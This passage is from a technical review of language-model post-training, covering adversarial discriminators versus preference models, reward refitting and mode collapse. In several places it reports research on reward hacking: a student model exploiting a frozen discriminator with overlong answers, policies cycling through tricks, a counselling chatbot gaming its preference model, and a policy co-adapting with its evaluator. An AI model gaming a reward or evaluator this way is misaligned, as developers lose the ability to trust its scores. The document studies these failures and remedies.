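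Doing the two kinds of training in sequence avoids some of this. Beltran-Velez and colleagues fit their discriminator once, so the generator trains against a fixed target, and they optimize human preferences only after the generator has moved closer to real images. The discriminator stage alone improved the generator's scores on models of human preference that it had never trained on. Adding preference training afterwards gave a better trade-off between preference and realism than preference training alone, with less of the oversaturated colour and excess brightness that such training tends to produce. They argue that when the generator is unrealistic, much of the preference model's training goes to faults that the data could have corrected, and that removing those faults first leaves matters of taste for the preference model to learn. Nobody has yet shown the same for language models with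 human demonstrations and human raters. VARL used a model as its judge, and the largest language model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

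## Should the reward keep changing during training?

Adversarial methods retrain the discriminator throughout training, while standard RLHF trains a preference model once and then leaves it fixed. Retraining changes the reward while the policy is learning from it, so an answer that earns a high reward now may earn a low one a hundred steps later. A fixed preference model avoids this problem, but the policy soon produces answers unlike any in that model's training data, and the scores for those answers may be unreliable.

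Suppose doctors' replies average 150 words and the model's average 100. A discriminator trained on both learns that longer replies are more likely to come from doctors. If the developer then freezes the discriminator, its score may keep rising with length, so the model can get a higher reward by writing 1,000 words. If the developer instead retrains the discriminator once the model's replies average 200 words, it learns that shorter replies are more likely to come from doctors, and the reward starts to favour them. But if the model changes a lot between updates to the discriminator, its replies may swing between too long and too short without settling.

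### How adversarial training goes wrong

The reward can fail when the discriminator separates the two sources too easily. Early in training, a reply about chest pain that omits one warning sign may score about as low as a reply that makes no sense, because the discriminator is nearly certain that a doctor wrote neither. The reward then barely distinguishes the two. VARL therefore pauses its discriminator's training when the discriminator gets too far ahead of the policy.

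A discriminator can also stop detecting faults that it used to penalize. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator's newest training data then contain refusals but no invented facts, so its score for invented facts can rise, and the model can return to inventing them. RARO's policy cycled through tricks in this way when trained without a replay buffer.

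The policy can oscillate even with a perfect discriminator. As with SPIN, a policy that fully optimizes the discriminator's log-odds before each refit will overshoot by more each time if β is below 0.5. Small policy steps between refits prevent this, because the policy closes only part of the gap before the reward changes.

### Remedies from control tasks

Several standard remedies make the discriminator less sensitive. A gradient penalty discourages large changes in its output when its input changes slightly, so that scores rise gradually from the policy's behaviour to the demonstrator's. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can magnify differences in its input. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls its parameters towards zero, come from ordinary supervised learning. Developers also slow the discriminator's learning,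 keep a replay buffer of the policy's past behaviour, or warm up the policy with SFT so that its outputs are harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's at the start.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini et al., 2021) compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on simulated control tasks. Dropout and weight decay often worked about as well as the penalties designed for adversarial training. A low learning rate for the discriminator and a large replay buffer helped, while the benefit of pretraining the policy on the demonstrations quickly disappeared. The best settings for demonstrations from trained programs were not always the best for human ones. This is a reason for caution about most results in this field, which relied on machine demonstrations.

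In the same year, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one setup for *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) report that those methods have since had mixed results and that adversarial ones often do as well or better.

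Chirra and colleagues looked at a different source of instability, the formula that converts the discriminator's log-odds into a reward. GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.69 for an action that the policy and the expert take equally often, and still gives 0.13 when the policy takes the action about seven times as often as the expert (log-odds of −2). Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 alternative formulas and tested each by training a policy with it on a simplified version of Space Invaders. The best formula keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and gives 0.25 and 0.002 in the same two cases. Its scores on that game were 12.5% higher than GAIL's, and it also did better on most of the other tasks.

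They then tested both formulas with several standard remedies on three small arcade games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's performance, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no remedy, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalization. The new formula averaged 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80 in the same three conditions. A remedy that stabilizes one adversarial method can evidently make another perform worse, so a developer can't just copy settings from control tasks to language models.

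### GAD: a discriminator that trains with the model

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a refitted and a frozen discriminator for language models. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, whose interface gives access to its answers but not its token probabilities. The demonstrations were GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots.

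Training has two stages:

1. In the warm-up, the student goes through SFT on the teacher's answers for one pass over the data. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a new output layer that gives a single score, and it learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. In the adversarial stage, which lasts two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator's scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning with GRPO, and the discriminator keeps training on pairs of teacher and student answers.

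GAD trains its discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, always marking the teacher's answer as the winner, so the discriminator is also a preference model. When Ye and colleagues used the GAN classification loss instead, the smallest Qwen student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9.

To score a model, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the model's out of ten. The model's score is its rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the two answers were rated equally. The table shows the results on held-out prompts of the kind used in training, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

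| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat SFT for every student. It also carried over better to other kinds of prompts. On Dolly, a separate set of instructions, SFT made all three Qwen models slightly worse, while GAD improved them by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to SFT's in most comparisons. The largest student scored slightly above its teacher, but it was less than two points below before training, so this scale barely distinguishes the two models.

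With the full warm-up, the 7B model scored 50.8. Without SFT for the student, it scored 49.7, probably because the discriminator could too easily tell its answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, it scored 49.0, slightly below SFT alone. Pairing the 3B student with a larger, 7B discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. These results fit the view that the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched.

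Ye and colleagues tested a fixed reward by giving a student one pass of SFT, training a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then freezing the discriminator and using it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average length. When the discriminator kept training with the student, this did not happen at any point during the run.

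This is good evidence against freezing a discriminator when almost nothing else restrains the policy. GAD's KL weight was only 0.001. In theory, fully optimizing a frozen discriminator's log-odds at that weight raises every density ratio to the power of 1,000. If one answer's ratio is 1% higher than another's, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 21,000. At a weight of 1, the same frozen discriminator should lead to exact imitation, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained an image generator with that weight. Ye and colleagues did not report results for a frozen discriminator with a strong KL penalty.

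Refitting the discriminator prevented runaway length, but the stable run did not match the teacher's length either. On the held-out prompts, the 14B student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 after GAD, compared with 329 for the teacher. On Dolly, they went from 202 to 263, while the teacher averaged 149. SFT came much closer to the teacher's length on both. For each model, Ye and colleagues picked the version with the best GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length.

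### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's data

Ma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, kept GAD's design and changed only the discriminator's training data. Their system stores 4,096 recent pairs of teacher and student answers, about 16 steps' worth, and draws half of each discriminator batch from this pool. These pairs replace new ones in the batch, so training the discriminator takes no extra computation. The policy still learns only from its newest answers.

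In the example where doctors ask about symptoms in 80% of replies and the policy does so in 20%, a discriminator trained on the policy's latest replies gives questions an advantage of 2.77. If half of the older replies in the pool ask about symptoms, 35% of the mixture does, and the advantage falls to 2.01. The reward still favours questions, but it reacts less to a single snapshot of the policy.

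The pool also adds bias. Once the policy asks questions 80% of the time, the correct advantage is zero, but the same pool would still give 0.77 and push the policy to ask more often than the doctors do. Ma and colleagues prove a benefit only for cases where the pool reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. Keeping only recent answers limits the bias but loses examples of faults that the policy last showed long ago.

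They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD, and had three models judge the results on four sets of prompts. The pool improved on GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points for each student and judge. These 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. GAD's advantage over SFT varied more in these experiments, from 0.1 to 2.4 points on average, so the original results may have somewhat overstated it.

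In one run of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues also tested the discriminator on the student's newest answers before each update. Its accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool, meaning that it scored the student's answers above the teacher's in most pairs. Average accuracy was about 90% with either method. At a perfect match it would be 50%, so the students were still easy to distinguish from GPT-5-Chat. Ma and colleagues therefore never fully tested the protection against exaggeration that a discriminator offers at a perfect match.

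### Spreading out the scores within a group

Another source of instability is a mismatch between the discriminator and the reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO compares the student's answers to the same prompt, but the discriminator learns only to score the teacher's answer above them. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that the discriminator's loss favours identical scores for the student's answers. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If the student answers instead score 1 and −1, the loss rises to 0.18, even though only the second set of scores shows which student answer is better.

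GRPO as used in GAD divides the score differences within each group of answers by their typical size, so tiny differences that may be noise become full-sized rewards. In a GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread less than 15% of the spread across all answers at that step. This share stayed about the same throughout the run, and in a separate test, doubling the number of answers per prompt lowered it only slightly.

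Cui and colleagues' GRGC adds a penalty that makes the discriminator spread each group's scores roughly like a bell curve. It also widens the gaps between answers that are already well separated before GRPO uses the scores. The share of groups with little spread fell below 2%. With GPT-5 as the teacher, four students with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than with GAD, and training took only about 0.1% longer. The two parts work best together. After one adversarial pass over the data, the penalty alone lowered the 3B Qwen model's score from 48.4 to 47.5, though it helped after a second pass.

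Forcing the scores apart would also be a problem if a student matched its teacher perfectly. The ideal discriminator would then score every answer equally, but GRGC would still separate the scores and reward meaningless differences. The students here are too far from their teachers for this problem to have appeared.

### Refitting a preference model

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that a preference model needs new data as the policy changes. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal, and the policy pursued that part to excess. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence endlessly. The labels in this test came from a program that knew the true score, so rater error can't explain the failure.

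Christiano and colleagues also had to train the policy on a changing reward. They chose reinforcement learning algorithms that can cope with such changes, rescaled the learned reward to a constant average and spread, and adjusted the bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that the policy kept exploring. They collected comparisons quickly at first, then halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early and still left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

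*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied a slower kind of refitting, in which the developer repeats the whole RLHF process several times. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward at any point. In each of four rounds, this model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then fitted a much smaller reward model to these labels and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy.

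In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, while the learned reward kept rising. Over-optimization decreased with each round, and by the fourth the true reward stayed positive even at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first round, which shows that the benefit came partly from fresher data, not just more data.

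Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted the policy from the SFT model in each round. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization even with an improved reward, partly because its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones.

Refitting the reward model much more often may avoid the need to restart. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. Their full method also chose pairs of answers that the reward model was uncertain about. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a policy whose reward model was trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the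 collapse by adding a small positive amount to every training signal, so that each update slightly favours the policy's own answers overall. Their raters were also simulated, by a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The two results are compatible. Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps between refits, which gave it plenty of time to exploit each reward model, while Asghari and colleagues corrected the reward before the policy could change much. As with discriminators, how much the policy changes between refits probably matters more than whether the reward changes at all.

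A developer can also keep the preference model frozen and change the rest of the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads a sample of the policy's answers every five steps, looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for each. A second model applies the penalties to every answer. In one test, a chatbot was trained as a mental health counsellor using psychologists' preferences. When the preference model was the only reward, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and the chatbot's score on an outside test of counselling peaked at 3.69 before falling to 3.39 by the end of training. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

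Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference model on the habits they had found, but the policy still exploited the new version. This suggests that retraining once is not enough, because the policy can shift to faults nobody has recorded yet. The penalties, by contrast, could respond to new habits as they appeared, but a language model decided which habits were undesirable, and the external tests can't rule out faults it overlooked.

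### What each refit costs

Refitting a discriminator requires no new human judgement. The developer already knows whether each answer came from a person or the policy, so every new answer comes with its label. GAD used the same 200,000 teacher answers throughout, and the teacher never rated a student's work. Refitting does take computing time, which came to about 30 hours on 16 high-end processors for the 14B student.

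Refitting a preference model requires someone to judge the new answers. This was cheap for Atari clips in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Medical answers take longer to judge and need more expensive raters. If a doctor needs three minutes per comparison, 20,000 comparisons take 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 200,000 comparisons collected in advance in Asghari and colleagues' experiment would take 10,000 hours, so continual refitting could reduce the total cost. But doctors would have to be available throughout training, or training would have to pause until they were.

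Some methods try to refit a preference model without new judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one that updates the reward model on groups of the policy's own answers during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail without human preference data. It also warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

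New judgements cost more partly because they add information that the old data lacks. If the policy begins to ask patients a useful question that no doctor in the data asked, a rater can mark it as an improvement, but a refitted discriminator cannot.

### What would settle the dispute

The evidence is strong enough to reject training a reward once and then optimizing it for a long time with almost no KL penalty. This failed with a discriminator in GAD and with preference models in experiments by Christiano, Wolf, Baldo and their colleagues. The evidence also favours keeping older outputs in the reward's training data. Ma and colleagues found this for discriminators and Wolf and colleagues for preference models, although their methods and measures differed. A reward trained on both old and new outputs changes more slowly than one trained only on the latest outputs, and it covers more of what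 the policy might do.

It is less clear whether a discriminator has to change at all when the KL penalty is strong. Repeating GAD's frozen-discriminator test with KL weights between 0.001 and 1 would answer this, and would show how much a stronger penalty lowers quality. None of these studies compares a refitted discriminator with a refitted preference model on the same task at equal total cost. A fair test would start both policies from the same SFT model, spend the same budget on doctors' demonstrations for one and doctors' comparisons for the other, and have other doctors judge both at regular intervals. It would need to run until the discriminator could barely distinguish its policy's outputs from the doctors', because only then is the discriminator's reward supposed to stop changing that policy.

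## Does training narrow the range of behaviour?

Training can leave a policy with a narrower range of output than people wanted, whether the developer freezes or refits the reward. Researchers call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as replies that recommend a painkiller. The term covers three different problems.

### Three things called mode collapse

A policy that learns by imitation can miss some of the demonstrated behaviour. For example, doctors might ask about other symptoms half the time and recommend a painkiller the other half, while the policy only ever recommends a painkiller. This is the original meaning of "mode collapse", a term that comes from GANs that learned to draw only some of the kinds of image in their data.

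A policy that maximizes a reward can concentrate on the highest-scoring output, even if others score almost as well. In this case, training has worked correctly, and the narrowing comes from the objective itself.

A policy can also copy narrow data faithfully. If every demonstration comes from a clinic whose doctors never ask questions, a perfect imitator won't ask them either.

Missed behaviour, concentration and narrow data all produce a model that keeps giving the same reply, so a developer can't tell which one has occurred by measuring how varied the output is. They need different remedies: better imitation for missed behaviour, a different objective for concentration, and more demonstrators for narrow data.

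### Why a discriminator can overlook an omission

An ideal discriminator penalizes omissions. In the headache example, it gave the questions log-odds of +3.9 because the narrow model hardly ever asked them. But calculating that score requires information about how often the policy gives each kind of reply. A painkiller reply from the narrow model may match a doctor's word for word, and nothing in it shows that the model gives everyone the same reply. A critic like RARO's, which compares one expert answer with one policy answer, has the same difficulty. If the doctor asked a question and the policy recommended a painkiller, either could be the doctor's reply, so the critic may reasonably call a tie, which earns the policy 0.6.

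Even a perfect discriminator can reward only the replies that the policy writes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how fast training shifts the balance between two outputs when a simple policy follows the exact gradient of its expected reward:

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B,

where p is an output's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose doctors give replies A and B equally often, and the reward is the ideal discriminator's log-odds. If the policy gives B 20% of the time, the formula gives a shift towards B at a rate of 0.44. At 1%, B's reward is much higher, but the rate is only 0.09, and at 0.01% it is 0.002. As B gets rarer, its reward grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the policy's chance of producing it falls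 in direct proportion.

With eight answers per prompt, as in GAD, a policy that gives B 0.01% of the time produces it for about one prompt in 1,250. Policy-gradient training can therefore rarely reinforce B, and it favours modes that the policy can already reach. GAD did this in a toy experiment, while SFT spread over all the teacher's modes. SFT raises the probability of every demonstration, even one the model would rarely produce, so this is another reason to warm up a policy with SFT before adversarial training.

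### Two examples from control tasks

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) shows that a policy can combine parts of different demonstrations when the discriminator receives one state and action at a time. People in a racing simulator demonstrated overtaking another car on either the left or the right. The GAIL policy passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Most of its individual states and actions resembled some demonstration, but the manoeuvre as a whole did not.

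In GAIL, matching the expert's occupancy measure is guaranteed to recover the expert's policy if the expert's action depends only on the current state. A group of drivers who each choose a side in advance doesn't meet this condition if the state doesn't record the choice.

InfoGAIL gives the policy a code that is drawn at random at the start of each run and stays fixed throughout it. A second network predicts the code from the policy's states and actions, and the policy earns extra reward when the prediction is right. This encourages the policy to drive in recognisably different ways under different codes. With two codes and no labels, one code came to produce passing on the left and the other passing on the right. The second network could also classify the human drivers' states and actions by passing side with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a network trained with labels. But the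 developer has to choose the number of codes and their frequencies in advance. With ten equally likely codes, a habit found in 1% of the demonstrators is unlikely to get its own code.

*AMP* (Adversarial Motion Priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used a discriminator to make simulated characters move naturally. The discriminator compared short transitions between poses with recordings of real or animated movement, and its score supplemented a task reward, such as one for crossing an obstacle course. The characters learned to combine running, jumping and rolling without anyone choosing which recording to follow. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to mode collapse. A character that only runs can still get a good style score if each stride looks natural. Leaving out some movements is acceptable here because the aim was to perform tasks in a given style, and a character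 doesn't need to roll when nothing is in its way.

InfoGAIL's particular failure is less likely in text, because a language model's state includes everything it has written so far and the discriminator can score the whole answer. However, the range of a model's answers can only be measured across many answers. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this when the developer knows the target frequencies. It counts how often the policy gives each answer, then computes the reward from those frequencies and the target ones. One version uses a formula close to GAIL's. To apply this method to medical advice, someone would first have to sort the answers into kinds.

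VARL's varied stories are encouraging evidence that a discriminator can preserve a language model's range of behaviour. The main results for GAD and RARO are quality scores, which don't show how much of the demonstrators' range their models covered.

### How preference training amplifies a majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analysed what RLHF and DPO do when people disagree. If a share p of raters prefers reply A to reply B, the best policy gives A with probability proportional to π_ref(A) · p^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the 80–20 split among doctors in the earlier example, which is odds of 4 to 1, became odds of 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

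According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even a narrow majority has a large effect in this range. If 55% prefer A, the best policy gives A 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the odds in favour of A are about 500 million to one.

Whether amplifying the majority's preference is a fault depends on why people disagree. In the conversations that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably noise. If twenty doctors in a hundred disagree with the rest because they misread the replies, amplifying the majority removes their mistakes, as a vote would, but if they had a different kind of patient in mind, it removes advice that some patients need. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same reward gap in both cases.

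Slocum and colleagues' remedy starts by splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · entropy of π − β · cross-entropy of π and π_ref.

The entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and the cross-entropy measures how improbable its answers are under the reference policy. Soft preference learning gives the entropy a separate weight, α. If α is 1 and the reference policy gives the competing replies equal probability, an 80–20 split among raters produces an 80–20 split in the model's replies, whatever the value of β.

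The experiments compared soft preference learning with ordinary DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO, the model often gave the doctor in a two-sentence story the same name, which was Amelia in both published examples. Sampling words more randomly made the stories more varied but also produced strings that weren't words. Soft preference learning achieved similar variety with much less damage to the text. The best results came from values of α between DPO's and 1, because quality fell when α was too high.

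### Why the KL penalty does not guarantee variety

GX-Chen and colleagues asked what a policy would look like if training solved the RLHF objective perfectly. From the formula for the best policy, they derived the balance between any two answers:

ln( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β.

The smaller the penalty weight β is, the more a difference in reward affects the ratio between two answers. If the rewards are equal, the answers keep their original ratio at every β. Suppose the reference policy recommends a painkiller 15 times as often as it asks questions, and a verifier gives both replies a reward of 1. The best policy keeps the ratio at 15 to 1, however weak the penalty is. If the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which answer is more likely. In one example, the more common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one 1.0, and the rarer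 answer became more likely when β fell below about 0.13.

A forward-KL penalty leads to a different best policy, but that policy can also be narrow, and it too preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. This is evidence against the common view, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hold in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, that reverse KL causes the collapse. They added a term that spreads the policy's probability over a group of answers according to their rewards, and raised solution quality on a set of hard optimization problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. Their result doesn't settle the disagreement, because the added term also changes the target from one best answer to several good ones.

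*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse. Both this result and GX-Chen and colleagues' are correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because the proof shows only that every answer the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be one in a million, which is of little use to a patient who needs the rarer reply. GX-Chen and colleagues are also more cautious in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version than in its title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and write that common settings "tend to specify" concentrated targets.

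GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer that scores above a threshold. It picks the good answer z that the reference policy finds most likely, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ).

Suppose the reference policy recommends a painkiller 90% of the time and asks questions 9% of the time, both replies are good, and β is 0.1. Asking questions then gets a bonus of 0.1 · ln 10, or about 0.23, which is just enough to make the two replies equally likely under the best policy.

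In a simple test, a language model had to output 1 or 2, and both were correct. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs ended close to an even split. The results were less clear on open-ended questions from real chatbot users. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.9 with ordinary training and between 4.1 and 4.6 with MARA, which also got higher scores from a reward model not used in training. But a measure of how far the answers differed in meaning was about 0.19 with both methods, below the original model's 0.22.

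MARA is designed to make good answers equally likely, but doctors may prefer different proportions. It also gives the largest bonuses to answers to which the reference policy gives a low probability. If the reward model mistakenly gives a strange answer a high score, MARA increases the effect of that mistake.

### How variety falls before training ends

Training can widen the gap in frequency between two equally good answers, even though the KL-penalized optimum would preserve their ratio. Suppose a model recommends a painkiller in 40% of its replies, asks questions in 10% and gives bad advice in the other 50%. Each good reply receives a reward of 1, bad advice receives 0, and there is no KL penalty. Under the gradient equation from Sinha, Elango and Liu, the painkiller recommendation grows faster than the questions because the model produces it more often. By the time bad advice has fallen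 to 1%, the ratio of painkiller recommendations to questions has grown from 4:1 to about 30:1.

Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support a claim that strong, because once every reply earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the exact gradient stops changing the policy. In practice, random sampling could still push the ratio further.

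One proposal is to divide each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group, so that common answers lose their advantage. This makes the reward more like a density ratio, which also has the policy's own frequency in the denominator. On a grid with four equally good regions, standard GRPO ended up in one region, while the modified version covered all four. The method needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same, which is straightforward to write for grid squares but not for pages of advice.

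### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers at each stage of training in Olmo 3, an openly released family of models with intermediate versions available. Thirteen versions, all with 7 billion parameters, each wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested social questions. The main measure was the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

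The three lines of models start from the same base model. The Think line had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other language models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line had the same kinds of training on examples from more sources, without the reasoning. RL-Zero had only the reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all the tasks.

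| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, and the final models' to about 1.8. The answers became less varied in meaning, not in wording. On stories, the Think line's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety.

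SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both lines, even though it is imitation and textbooks describe its forward KL loss as covering every mode. DPO also narrowed the output when some variety remained, as in the Instruct line. These results contradict the simple claim that imitation preserves variety and preference training destroys it. The RL-Zero models kept the most variety but were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of problems in a standard set of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

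However, the comparison is with the base model, so it doesn't show that SFT failed to reproduce its demonstrations. The Think examples came from only two teachers, and a perfect copy of two similar teachers would also be narrow. Karouzos and colleagues favour this explanation, and the Instruct line gives it some support. The Instruct SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost. The 38% in the table is the loss that remained after this partial recovery. A firmer test would change only the number of teachers, which this study did not do.

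Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. For following precise instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained, and for mathematics, 57% to 64% did. On one set of programming problems 38% remained, and on another, HumanEval, under 10% did, so nearly all the variety lost there came from removing errors. Even so, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs were fairly similar in structure.

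Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On the school mathematics problems, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer when each had 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

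### Imitating a broad population

If narrow data caused the loss in the Think line, SFT on data from a broad population should preserve that population's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this by comparing models with the people they were supposed to imitate. Its measure is how often two independent answers to the same question match, with the model's match rate divided by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people.

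Four small models were trained on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One model that started close to it reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, then came back down with more data.

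On programming problems, the untrained models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. SFT on human solutions moved all four closer to 1, reducing variety where it was above the human level and increasing it where it was below.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from people to the model, which is the divergence that SFT reduces. A divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. This is a loose limit when human answers rarely match. If two people's answers match 5% of the time, the model's answers could still match 15% of the time.

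These results support imitation as a way to preserve variety, but only with enough data from the right population. They also show that plain SFT can preserve variety without a discriminator. The evidence is strongest for survey questions with a few fixed options, but medical replies can vary in many more ways. A model could also be as varied as doctors while giving different advice, so matching their level of variety doesn't prove that its answers are the right ones.

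### Losing the ability to switch

A model with one usual answer may still give another when someone asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether narrow training damages this ability too. Its questions are about everyday decisions and have two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. Models were trained towards one side with SFT, DPO or RLHF, then tested on questions not used in training.

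SFT soon led the models to choose the trained side on nearly every question when the prompt did not specify a view. With more training, they also failed more often to give the other side's answer when instructed to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and weaker KL penalties made the second one worse.

Usually the models no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view. Less often, they recognised it but gave the other answer. Dierking and colleagues then trained the worst-affected models only to identify which answer expressed which view. The models' ability to follow either view rose from near zero to over 90%, while they mostly kept their usual answers. The two tasks had similar wording, so the improvement may partly reflect practice with that kind of prompt.

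They also propose adding a penalty to RLHF when the mix of views in the model's answers differs from a mix that the developer has chosen. In theory, the resulting probability of each view is proportional to

(its probability under ordinary RLHF)^(1−w) · (its chosen share)^w,

where w rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. Suppose ordinary RLHF favours one view by a million to one and the developer wants 4 to 1. At w = 0.5 the odds are still about 2,000 to 1, and at w = 0.9 they are 14 to 1, so only a strong penalty gets close to the chosen mix. In preliminary tests, the method moved the mix towards its target while the model still learned to favour the rewarded side of a different cultural question.

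### When lost variety is a safety problem

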